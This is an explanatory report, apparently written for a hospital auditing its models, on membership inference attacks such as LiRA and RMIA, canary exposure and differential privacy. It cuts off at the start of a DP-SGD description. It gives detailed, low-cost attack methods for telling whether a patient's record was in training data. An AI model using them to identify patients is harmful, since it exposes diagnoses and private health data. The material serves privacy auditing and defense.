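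5. Query the hospital's model, convert its answer to a logit, and divide the height of the "trained" curve at that point by the height of the "untrained" one. Flag the X-ray as a member if this likelihood ratio is above a cut-off, which the tester sets to keep the FPR low.

Suppose the "trained" curve has a mean of 3, the other has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.8. The means correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 73%. If the hospital's model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 88%, the two curves are about equally high, so the tester learns almost nothing. If it gives 97%, the "trained" curve is about 100 times as high as the other.

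The Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no test catches more members at a given FPR than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the model to one number and assumes a shape for the curves. Assuming a shape leaves only four numbers to estimate per record, so Carlini and colleagues could train 400 times fewer models than an earlier method that assumed no particular shape and still match its performance. The same set of reference models also works for every record, as long as each record is in half of the training sets.

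With 256 reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 8.4% of the members for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 27.6% for a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. Flagging the records with the lowest loss caught almost no members of either training set, and the original attack by Shokri and colleagues caught 0.3% and 1.6% respectively. For a small language model, LiRA flagged only 1.4% of the members. Language models raise further problems for membership tests.

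An outside attacker may not know which patient to look for until after training the reference models. The offline version of LiRA handles this case by using only reference models trained without the patient's record and measuring how unusual the target model's confidence on that record is compared with theirs. The hospital has all its records from the start, so it can use the full, online version.

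### Managing with one or two reference models

Many testers and most attackers cannot train hundreds of models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) presents an attack, RMIA, that can work with one or two. RMIA needs only an average from these reference models, whereas LiRA needs a full distribution for each record. RMIA judges whether a record stands out by comparing it with other records.

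For a record x, let r(x) be the target model's probability for the correct answer divided by the reference models' average probability for it. The tester computes the same ratio for many comparison records z. The membership score of x is the share of these for which

r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ

where γ is 1 or a little more. Say the hospital's model gives a man's X-ray 90% and the one reference model gives it 60%, so his ratio is 1.5. That could simply mean that the hospital has the better model. But if his ratio is at least as high as those of 990 out of 1,000 comparison X-rays, better quality in general can't explain it, and his score is 0.99. With γ set to 1, flagging scores of 0.99 and above should produce an FPR of about 1%.

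Strictly, the average should cover both models trained on the record and models trained without it. When no reference model has trained on the record, RMIA scales the average up to compensate, so the attacker doesn't have to train new models for each patient.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10, using only reference models that had not trained on the record:

| Reference models | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR at 0.01% FPR | Offline LiRA: AUC | Offline LiRA: TPR at 0.01% FPR |
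|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 1.19% | 0.532 | 0.48% |
| 2 | 0.701 | 1.71% | 0.544 | 0.67% |
| 4 | 0.710 | 2.91% | 0.546 | 0.97% |
| 127 | 0.717 | 4.18% | 0.552 | 1.37% |

As reference models are added beyond the first, RMIA's AUC barely improves, but its true positive rate at a very low false positive rate more than triples. A hospital that uses a single reference model will therefore get a fair idea of the average risk but may badly underestimate the risk to the most exposed patients.

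With 254 reference models, online LiRA nearly matched RMIA on AUC (0.720 against 0.723), though RMIA still had the higher true-positive rate. But Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, cite a comparison in which LiRA, given enough reference models, found substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A tester who has trained that many reference models can use them to run both attacks.

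RMIA also works, though less well, when the reference models were trained on a different dataset from the target model, so an attacker can download a reference model instead of training one. Knolle and colleagues tested this on two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public library. One was trained on CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The only reference model was a third model from the library, trained on yet another dataset. The researchers queried the target once for each X-ray, used 500 of its other answers for comparison, and trained no models themselves. An ordinary computer without a graphics processor would have been enough. The attack's AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

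These two figures may overstate how well the attack recognises training data. The non-members for each model were 25,000 X-rays from the other hospital. A model tends to do better on X-rays from its own hospital, even ones it wasn't trained on, so the attack may partly have recognised the hospital. Knolle and colleagues warn that the figures aren't comparable with standard ones, but add that a real attacker would also face such a mixture. That is true of someone searching records from many hospitals. An attacker who already knows that a man had his X-ray at Stanford would probably do worse than 0.61 suggests, and a test using Stanford X-rays left out of training would show how much worse. The experiment does show that an outsider needs almost no resources to run the attack.

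### What the average hides about individual patients

In their main experiment, Knolle and colleagues measured how exposed each patient was. They used seven clinical datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown |
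| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 |

For each dataset, they trained 200 small models, each on a random half of the patients, and treated every one as a possible target. Any given record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 100. They fitted LiRA's two bell curves to these models' answers and calculated the AUC for that single record:

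AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the earlier example, the means were 3 and 1 and both standard deviations were 0.8, so the fraction is 2 / √1.28, or about 1.77, and the AUC is Φ(1.77), or about 0.96. If someone picked at random one model that had trained on the X-ray and one that hadn't, the first would be the more confident one in about 96 of 100 such picks.

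The researchers measured privacy risk for each patient, so they trained each model on all of a patient's records or none of them, and used the highest score among those records as the patient's score. When they first split the data by record, they underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records, presumably because models trained without a given X-ray had often been trained on a similar one.

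On all seven datasets, the attack's average performance was close to guessing, but a small group of patients was highly exposed, and the attack recognised some of their records almost perfectly. The average TPR at a very low FPR, which experts now recommend measuring, didn't reveal this either. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an even more extreme case from earlier research, in which the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for individual records.

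The number of exposed patients rose steeply with the capacity of the model. On Fitzpatrick 17k, the researchers counted how many patients had an AUC of at least 0.95:

| Model | Patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64 × 64 pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same transformer, 128 × 128 pixel images | 1 in 10 |

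Nobody knows which of these skin images belong to the same person, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient, and 1 in 10 means about 1,650 images. The biggest increase in risk came from giving the same transformer sharper images, so the number of parameters can't explain the whole trend. The researchers also trained every network with settings they had tuned for the smallest one, and better settings might have reduced the leak. Still, diagnoses on this dataset improved a lot with the larger models, so a developer would have good reason to choose them. On CheXpert, the risk also rose with capacity, though less. The transformers there exposed more patients than the convolutional networks and also made worse diagnoses.

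Patients from small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency department data, Black patients appeared there 31% more often than their share of the dataset would suggest, patients with cancer 18% more often, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, 126% more often. In the mammogram data, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density, without tumour labels. The over-represented groups mostly made up less than 20% of their dataset, but over-representation had only a weak to moderate correlation with group size, so other factors must matter too. The researchers caution that differences in breast density probably confound the comparison by race in the mammogram data.

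A likely reason is that a model can learn what a common case looks like from thousands of patients but has to learn a rare one from the few in its training data. Some theoretical work suggests that models must fit individual records closely to reach their best accuracy on rare cases. If so, a hospital can't always remove the risk through more careful training without losing accuracy on rare diseases.

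Most attackers won't have a patient's complete file. Knolle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the emergency department data with everything blanked out except age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack was generally weaker, but some patients still had high scores. The same happened when the attacker had only one of the twelve signals in an electrocardiogram.

### How far to trust a patient's score

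Even with an AUC of 0.96, an attacker who allows few false positives would often miss the patient. With the curves from the example, a cut-off with an FPR of 1% would detect the X-ray in 57% of the models that trained on it, and one with an FPR of 0.1% would detect it in only 28%. A report should therefore give each exposed patient's TPR at a low FPR alongside the AUC.

Taking the highest of many scores also raises the result by chance. The women in the mammogram data had about 18 images each. Even if none of a woman's images revealed that she was in the training data, random error with 200 models would lift her highest score from 0.5 to roughly 0.57. This matters when a hospital counts mildly exposed patients, but the effect is too small to explain scores of 0.95.

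Jälkö and colleagues found a larger problem, which arises when all the models learn from random halves of the same dataset. Their training sets overlap heavily, so the models vary less than they would if each had fresh data. This makes the bell curves too narrow and the AUC too high. If each model uses N of the N₊ available records, the measured variance is about 1 − N/N₊ times the true variance, or half of it when N is half of N₊. In the example, correcting for this lowers the AUC from 0.96 to 0.89.

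Knolle and colleagues trained their models on halves of the data, so many of their highest scores might fall in the same way. The simple correction probably goes too far, because some of the variation between models comes from random choices during training rather than from the data. The uncorrected figure would also be right for an attacker who knew the hospital's whole pool of patients and needed only to work out which half the hospital had used. For other attackers, the right figure is probably between the two, and the hospital could report both.

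The same paper shows why a pooled FPR can mislead. Testers usually pool everyone's scores and choose one cut-off that wrongly flags, say, 0.1% of non-members. But some people are much more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, which can make one training method look more private than another when it isn't. Jälkö and colleagues suggest rescaling each person's score against models that weren't trained on that person's record, so that the same cut-off gives everyone the same FPR.

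### The argument that these attacks are weak threats

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that researchers have made these attacks look more dangerous than they are. They set out five conditions that an attack must meet to be a genuine threat, and checked 13 well-known attacks across 61 attack-dataset pairs.

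| Condition | What it requires | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Something sensitive to disclose | The training data covers a whole population, nobody else matches what the attacker knows about the target but differs in the secret, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered a whole population |
| No overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data | 10 of 37 pairs passed; 24 lacked the figures |
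| A competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best available | 12 of 50 pairs passed; 11 lacked the figures |
| Reliable flags | The FPR is near zero, and at least 95% of flags are right when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 pairs passed |
| Reasonable cost | The attacker doesn't have to train several extra models or send a great many queries | 8 of 13 attacks cost too much |

No attack met all of the last four conditions on any dataset. LiRA passed the reliability condition on four of its five datasets and RMIA on all five, but they failed other conditions, mostly because the target models were overfitted or out of date.

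This is a fair complaint about the experiments in older papers, but a weaker argument that good models are safe, because an attack that hasn't been tried on a good model might still work on one. Knolle and colleagues took explicit steps against overfitting, and their models came within a few percentage points of published results, yet some patients were still highly exposed. The review also seems too harsh on RMIA when it says the attack takes a lot of resources. RMIA may need several reference models and many comparison queries, but the attack on the public X-ray models needed one downloaded model and reused answers it already had.

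The point about reliable flags is stronger. Researchers usually test with equal numbers of members and non-members, whereas a real attacker may have to find a few members among many other people. If π is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

One attack in the review had a TPR of 7.3% at an FPR of 0.1%. Suppose an attacker tries it on 100,000 people:

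| Members among the 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (50%) | 3,650 | 50 | 99% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 730 | 90 | 89% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 73 | 99 | 42% |

The attack is equally good in all three rows, and only the attacker's prior knowledge differs. An insurer who picks names from the phone book is in the bottom row or worse. One who knows that a man was a lung patient at this hospital in the years the training data covers may be in the top row. The hospital should work out the precision for the best-informed attacker it considers likely, and be careful about publishing details that narrow down the candidates.

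A precision of 42% is also far from harmless, because a flag raises the chance that someone is a member from 1% to 42%. Jebreel and colleagues write that an attack threatens privacy if it significantly shifts what the attacker believes, and by that standard this one does. They require 95% precision because anything less lets the patient plausibly deny the claim. Denial is useful in court or against a newspaper, but much less so against someone who never has to make the accusation openly. In *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Knolle imagines a former cancer patient whose data went into a tumour model. An insurer obtains this information and charges a higher premium, and the patient never finds out why.

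The review's most general argument concerns deniability and applies however good the attack is. Suppose an attacker knows a woman's age, postcode and job, and learns that a matching record was in the training data. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, so she can deny that it is hers. If the data does cover the whole population, she is certainly in it, but the attacker already knew that. Jebreel and colleagues call this the "membership paradox".

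The paradox works well against an attacker who has only a few common facts and wants to infer a missing one. It doesn't work for the X-ray, because nobody else has the same X-ray. It also fails when everybody in the training data has the same condition. If a model is trained only on HIV patients, membership reveals that a person has HIV, even if the data covers only some of the country's patients. The review accepts that revealing membership in such a group can itself violate privacy, so its conclusion that these attacks are generally weak threats shouldn't reassure a hospital whose training data comes from a single-disease clinic.

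### Whether the attack flags the same people twice

Jebreel and Sánchez also worked on the LiRA study that cites the comparison with RMIA. That study tests the attack under conditions closer to practice. Jebreel and colleagues gave the attacker 256 reference models but didn't let it use the target's own membership labels to choose the cut-off. They also trained better target models, first with stronger measures against overfitting and then with transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on a large public image collection.

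| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new images | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.6% | 10.3% | 99% | 95% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 91% | 67% |
| The same plus transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 71% | 49% |

The TPR column uses the ideal cut-off for each target. For the precision columns, the attacker learned a cut-off from the reference models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, but often missed that rate.

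On CIFAR-10, privacy and accuracy improved together, whereas on the skin images one improved as the other got worse. Knolle's most exposed model had also benefited from transfer learning, so transfer learning alone doesn't protect patients. The results may differ because the photographs in CIFAR-10 resemble those in the public collection, so the model has little left to learn from any one of them, while skin diseases look quite different. The untuned training settings may also have made the skin model leak more. The CIFAR-10 figures are also averages. Nobody has run both designs on the same medical data, so a hospital can't assume that transfer learning will help and has to test its own model.

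The LiRA study also offers a warning sign that takes little compute to check. Across 41 training set-ups, the attack succeeded more often when the ratio of loss on new data to loss on training data was higher (rank correlation 0.78), and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. A model's accuracy may not reveal this risk. The standard CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy gap of only 6 percentage points, so it would pass the review's test for overfitting, but its loss ratio was 71. A high ratio is a good reason to retrain before running a full audit, but a low ratio doesn't show that a model is safe, since GPT-2 had a ratio of only about 1.1 and still leaked.

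The study's most awkward finding for auditors is that LiRA doesn't flag the same records each time. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 12 times, changing only the random seeds. At a target FPR of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. At 0.1%, the overlap was 15.2%.

Requiring agreement across 12 runs is strict. A typical list had about 1,550 images, and roughly a quarter of them appeared in all 12 lists, while any two lists shared about half of their combined images. The order of the scores was much more stable than the lists. When an image dropped out of the most exposed 1% in one run, it was still in the top 6% about nine times out of ten. So the hospital would do better to rank everyone and examine a wider group, such as the top 10%, where any two runs agreed on about 83% of the images. It shouldn't run LiRA once,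 remove the patients it flags and declare the rest safe.

None of this makes a released model safer, as Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital releases one model, and it doesn't help a patient exposed by that model that another training run would have exposed someone else. Knolle's scores describe results across 200 possible models, so the hospital should also run the attack on the exact model it plans to release.

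Much of the remaining disagreement comes from testing under different conditions. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit mode, in which the tester knows who the members are and can tune the attack accordingly, from an attack mode, in which an outsider has to tune it on reference models. Knolle's patient scores belong to the audit mode, and the precision figures in the LiRA study belong to the attack mode. The attack mode gives a reasonable estimate of today's risk for a model behind a web page, which the hospital can withdraw. For open weights, the audit mode is the safer guide because attackers may get better at choosing their cut-offs.

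### When membership alone reveals a diagnosis

Knolle and colleagues give a real example of a model for which being in the training data reveals a diagnosis. The model uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. These tests don't normally show that someone has cancer, but everyone in the training data had it. If an attack on such a model has a precision of 89%, a person it flags has at least an 89% chance of having or having had cancer. If only 5% of the people in the training data had cancer, a flagged person's chance would be around 5%, which may be hardly more than the attacker would have guessed without the attack.

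The attack is a little harder than this suggests, because LiRA and RMIA both use the model's confidence in the correct answer. For the immunotherapy model, the correct answer is whether the treatment worked, which an insurer who doesn't know about the cancer can't know. The insurer could try both answers, but would probably misidentify more people as being in the training data. The danger is greatest when an attacker can easily obtain the record and guess the label, and being in the training data reveals something that neither the record nor the label shows. An example would be a mammogram model that predicts breast density, if all the women in its training data had gone on to develop cancer.

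Before training any reference models, the hospital can check what recognising a patient's record would reveal by listing what all or nearly all its training patients have in common, such as a disease, a clinic, a drug trial or a type of insurance. A few patients with an AUC of 0.95 may be an acceptable risk if the patients share only a chest X-ray at a large general hospital. But if they all came from an HIV clinic, even one such patient is a serious problem, even when the average AUC is close to chance.

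## Why membership tests are harder to trust on language models

Membership inference works much worse on large language models than on image classifiers. For a while researchers believed otherwise, because a flaw in the standard benchmarks made weak attacks look successful. This matters for the version of the hospital's model that writes reports.

### Why the signal is faint

Developers usually train an image classifier on the same images many times, but they train large language models on so much text that the model sees most of it only about once. One pass (an epoch) leaves little trace of an ordinary passage. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, measured how fast the trace grows with repeated epochs. They trained a model with 140 million parameters on about 500,000 web texts and attacked it with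 LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack. The AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and the attack was almost perfect after 13.

Near duplicates make members and non-members hard to tell apart. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of the seven-word sequences in texts held out of the Pile also appeared in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central and 76.9% for code from GitHub. A non-member can therefore have a low loss because the model has trained on much of its wording.

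Membership tests can also miss lightly edited copies of training texts. Duan and colleagues replaced about 5% of the tokens in some training texts with words of similar meaning. A loss cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members flagged fewer than 3% of the altered texts. An auditor who tests a lightly edited copy of a patient's note could conclude that the model never trained on it, even though nearly all of its content was in the training data.

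The third problem is cost. LiRA needs many reference models, and few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model even twice. Another organisation's model is a poor substitute, because it was probably trained on much of the same web text. Duan and colleagues tried several such models. Most gave poor results, and combining them all didn't help much.

### The usual scores

Testers therefore tend to use cheaper scores, which they can calculate from the probabilities the model gives to each token:

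| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Loss | Flags a text if its average loss per token is low |
| Min-K% | Averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, such as the bottom 20%, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model predicts badly |
| Compression ratio | Divides the loss by the text's size after compression with the program zlib, so that a text doesn't look memorised just because it is repetitive |
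| Reference model | Subtracts another model's loss on the same text, to allow for texts that any model would predict well |
| Neighbourhood | Compares the text's loss with the average loss of slightly altered copies |

### Benchmarks that a blind classifier can beat

These scores seemed to work well on WikiMIA, a popular benchmark. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which most language models have probably trained on. Its non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards, which older models can't have seen. The best published attack flagged 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

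Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, identified 94.7% of member pages at the same FPR without querying a language model. They trained a simple classifier on 80% of the pages to tell the two groups apart by their words, then tested it on the rest. A cruder rule, which called a page a member if the latest date on it was before 2023, identified 52.3%.

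A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone. Das and colleagues built one for each of eight benchmarks, and each beat the best reported attack, sometimes only narrowly. The attacks may still have used some information from the models, but they could have scored well just by reacting to dates and vocabulary, so the benchmarks can't show whether they detected membership.

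Matching members and non-members more carefully often fails to remove the differences between them. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) re-examined a benchmark from Meeus's earlier work, which used books from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The earlier researchers had chosen members and non-members with similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. A blind classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its files. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of every book, the classifier's AUC was still 0.89. One clue was old spellings such as "mediæval", which were less common in the books the library added later.

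A gap of one month between two sets of texts can be enough to tell them apart. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023 and found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a marker from one conference's template.

The hospital would make the same mistake if it trained on notes up to 2024 and used notes from 2025 as non-members. New drugs and note templates would distinguish the later notes from the earlier ones. Knolle and colleagues' test of public X-ray models had a similar weakness because its non-members came from a different hospital.

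### What remains after a random split

The remedy is to choose the non-members at random before training. The Pile's creators set aside a test set this way, and Pythia's developers trained their models only on the rest. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a blind classifier does little better than chance on this split.

The attacks do little better than guessing on language models. Duan and colleagues ran all five scores on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No score reached an AUC of 0.6 (guessing gives 0.5) on any source of text except GitHub code. On Wikipedia articles, the largest model's loss gave an AUC of 0.516, and the best score, which used a reference model, gave 0.579. Meeus and colleagues tried five newer attacks on a Pythia model, and none did significantly better than guessing.

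On GitHub code, the AUC rose to about 0.7, but Duan and colleagues had first removed held-out texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. Programmers copy so much code that the files left over were unusual, and a blind classifier could recognise many of them. Duan and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which kept only held-out texts that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The table compares Duan and colleagues' AUCs for the loss score on the largest Pythia model with the blind AUCs that Meeus and colleagues measured on the same benchmark.

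| Source | Light filter: blind | Light filter: loss | Strict filter: blind | Strict filter: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.666 |
| PubMed Central | 0.508 | 0.506 | 0.783 | 0.780 |
| arXiv papers | 0.501 | 0.527 | 0.730 | 0.787 |
| GitHub | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.860 | 0.878 |

The attack appears to improve enormously with the strict filter, but a classifier that never queries the model gets most of the same improvement. Duan and colleagues used this filter to study the effect of overlap and advised against using it to build benchmarks.

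Leaving the overlap in makes the attack's task harder, but filtering only the non-members makes it artificially easy. A fairer filter would apply the same rule to both groups, so that a member is also removed if it overlaps too much with the rest of the training data. The hospital could filter its notes this way and then run a blind classifier to check that the two groups still look the same.

Scores based on generated text have the same problem. Maricato measured how much of a document's true continuation appeared in a model's samples and added this score to a blind classifier's prediction. On text from the Pile split, this raised the AUC by only 0.009, which could be due to chance. Yet the same family of models reproduced contact details in his extraction test, so a membership AUC near 0.5 does not show that a model won't leak its training data.

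### Whether a stronger attack would succeed

Poor results could mean that the scores that take little compute are bad or that the models leave little to detect. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models with GPT-2's design, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. The largest models learned from about 50 million web texts each.

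With one epoch of training and the usual amount of text for each model's size, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was only 0.553. For a model with 140 million parameters, increasing the number of reference models from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by 0.2%, so adding more probably wouldn't have made LiRA much stronger. RMIA, which is designed to work with few reference models, had a higher AUC than LiRA with 4 reference models (0.643 against 0.594) but a lower one with 64 (0.658 against 0.678).

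So there is a modest signal. Many language models in use today are hundreds of times larger than the largest one in this experiment, and the results don't show a simple trend that a tester could extend to them. The AUC rose and fell as the models grew, partly because Hayes and colleagues gave larger models more text. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones were consistently easier to attack.

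As with image classifiers, LiRA often flags different examples when training is repeated. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 302 million parameters 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set their order. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. The average AUC was 0.752 and hardly varied between copies. But at an FPR of 2%, the attack's decisions on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that it flagged each of these texts in roughly 52 to 75 of the 127 copies.

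Lowering the FPR didn't solve the problem. At 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags still concerned texts of this kind.

The order of the training data probably explains some of this. LiRA detected texts more easily if they came late in training, and a text that comes late in one run may come early in another. The most exposed texts also tended to be longer and to contain rarer words. An auditor who can't test everything should include some long, unusual documents from the end of training.

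Hayes and colleagues ran an extraction test on the 1,000 texts most exposed to LiRA in one model and found no correlation between a text's exposure to LiRA and how easily it could be extracted. The hospital therefore can't use a membership test to choose which notes to check for extraction.

### When fine-tuned models are easier to test

Membership tests are more useful on a fine-tuned model if the developer used a small dataset, trained on it several times and still has the base model. The hospital's report-writing version may well meet all three conditions. Repetition strengthens the signal, as it did in the experiment with 500,000 texts. The hospital can also keep a random group of patients out of the fine-tuning data.

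The base model also makes a good reference model. Savine (2024) lists it as one possible comparison in *AI Safety*, a study of Meta's Llama 2 fine-tuned on reports of drug side effects. The base model has the same general knowledge of English as the fine-tuned model but, if the hospital's notes were never public, has not learned from them. Suppose a note's average loss per token falls from 2.6 in the base model to 1.4 after fine-tuning. Some of that 1.2 drop comes from learning the hospital's general style, which helps with every patient's notes. If the loss on held-back patients' notes falls by 0.7 on average, only the remaining 0.5 suggests that the model trained on this note.

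The hospital can also train its own reference models, because fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Savine found that memorisation increased with the size of this added set, though by less and less as the set grew. The reference models should therefore use the same settings as the model under test.

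A patient with many notes gives the tester more evidence. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues combined scores from individual paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets, and reported success on both pretrained and fine-tuned models. But Meeus and colleagues barely beat chance when they combined scores across whole research papers in the Pile. The hospital could try the method on its held-back patients before relying on it.

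A good result covers only the fine-tuning data and doesn't show whether the base model leaks something it learned earlier.

### A checklist for a reported result

1. Did the tester choose the non-members at random before training? For medical notes, the split should be by patient. A reader should be wary of non-members that the tester collected later or from somewhere else.

2. How well does a blind baseline do on the same examples? An AUC of 0.70 means little if a word-counting classifier gets 0.68. The most informative figure is how much the attack improves on the blind prediction when the tester combines them.

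3. What is the TPR at a low FPR, and are there enough non-members to measure it? In one of Hayes's experiments, a second epoch raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744, but the attack caught fewer members at the lowest FPRs. The WikiMIA excerpts that Maricato used included only 142 non-members, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

4. Does the report give results for individual examples? It should show how many texts or patients the attack identifies reliably, and what they have in common.

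5. Did the tester repeat the experiment with different random seeds? Training several copies of the target shows whether the same people are exposed each time. If the developer can train the target only once, the tester can instead repeat the attack with new sets of reference models and report how often the decisions change.

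## Planting test records and checking a differential privacy guarantee

Many membership tests on language models fail because the members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training. A developer who controls the training run can avoid this by making up test records, called canaries, planting a random half of them in the training data and leaving out the rest. Canaries can also show that a mathematical privacy guarantee is false, but they can't prove that it is true.

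### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number had the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

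They turned the ranking into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

There are 10⁹ nine-digit numbers, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9 bits. One that ranks thousandth has about 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need.

An unplanted number has a median exposure of 1, because half of all numbers rank in the top half. An exposure of 1 or 2 therefore doesn't show memorisation, although *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, equates no memorisation with an exposure of 0. By chance alone, one unplanted string in 32 reaches an exposure of 5. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible strings. A four-digit code can't exceed 13.3 bits, so testers can't directly compare its exposure with that of a nine-digit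 number.

Scoring a billion strings is slow, so testers usually score a random sample. If none of 1,000 random alternatives is more probable than the canary, the tester can be 95% confident that the canary's exposure is above 8 bits. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled scores and extrapolating.

Exposure can reveal memorisation that an extraction test misses. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it on fine-tuned models because it compares the true code's probability with that of other codes, so it can detect a slight increase in probability even when the model never outputs the code. In the financial news experiment, greedy decoding would have missed the top-ranked number because the most probable first digit was 0, and the number began with a different digit. A smarter search found it after about 100,000 queries. When Carlini and colleagues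 repeated the experiment with different training settings, their search always recovered the canary if its estimated exposure was above 33 and never did if it was below 31.

They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting canaries (random word sequences) among about a billion training sequences. A canary planted once left no measurable trace. Even one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for their search to find it.

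For its report-writing model, the hospital could invent patients with random nine-digit record numbers and plant their notes one, five or twenty times. For the X-ray classifier, it could plant X-rays with a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses could make the classifier worse, so the hospital may prefer to plant them in a test copy trained in the same way. This would test the training method, but the hospital would still need to test the model it releases.

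### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits one record's influence in terms of probability, because training involves chance and the same data can produce many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The "record" here is whatever the developer has chosen as the privacy unit.

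Suppose the hospital tosses a fair coin to decide whether to train on a man's record. Before seeing the model, an attacker has even odds of guessing whether it was used. If δ is 0, any given model is at most e^ε times as likely with his record as without it. Seeing the model can therefore raise the odds to at most e^ε to 1, so the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

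| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A guarantee of 8 therefore rules out almost nothing in theory, although real attacks usually do much worse than the limit.

δ is an allowance for failure and must be tiny. A program that published each patient's file with probability 0.001 and otherwise revealed nothing would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. With 100,000 patients, it would publish about 100 files. Developers therefore usually choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

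The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, calculates the change to the parameters that would reduce the loss on them (the gradient), and moves the parameters in that direction. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

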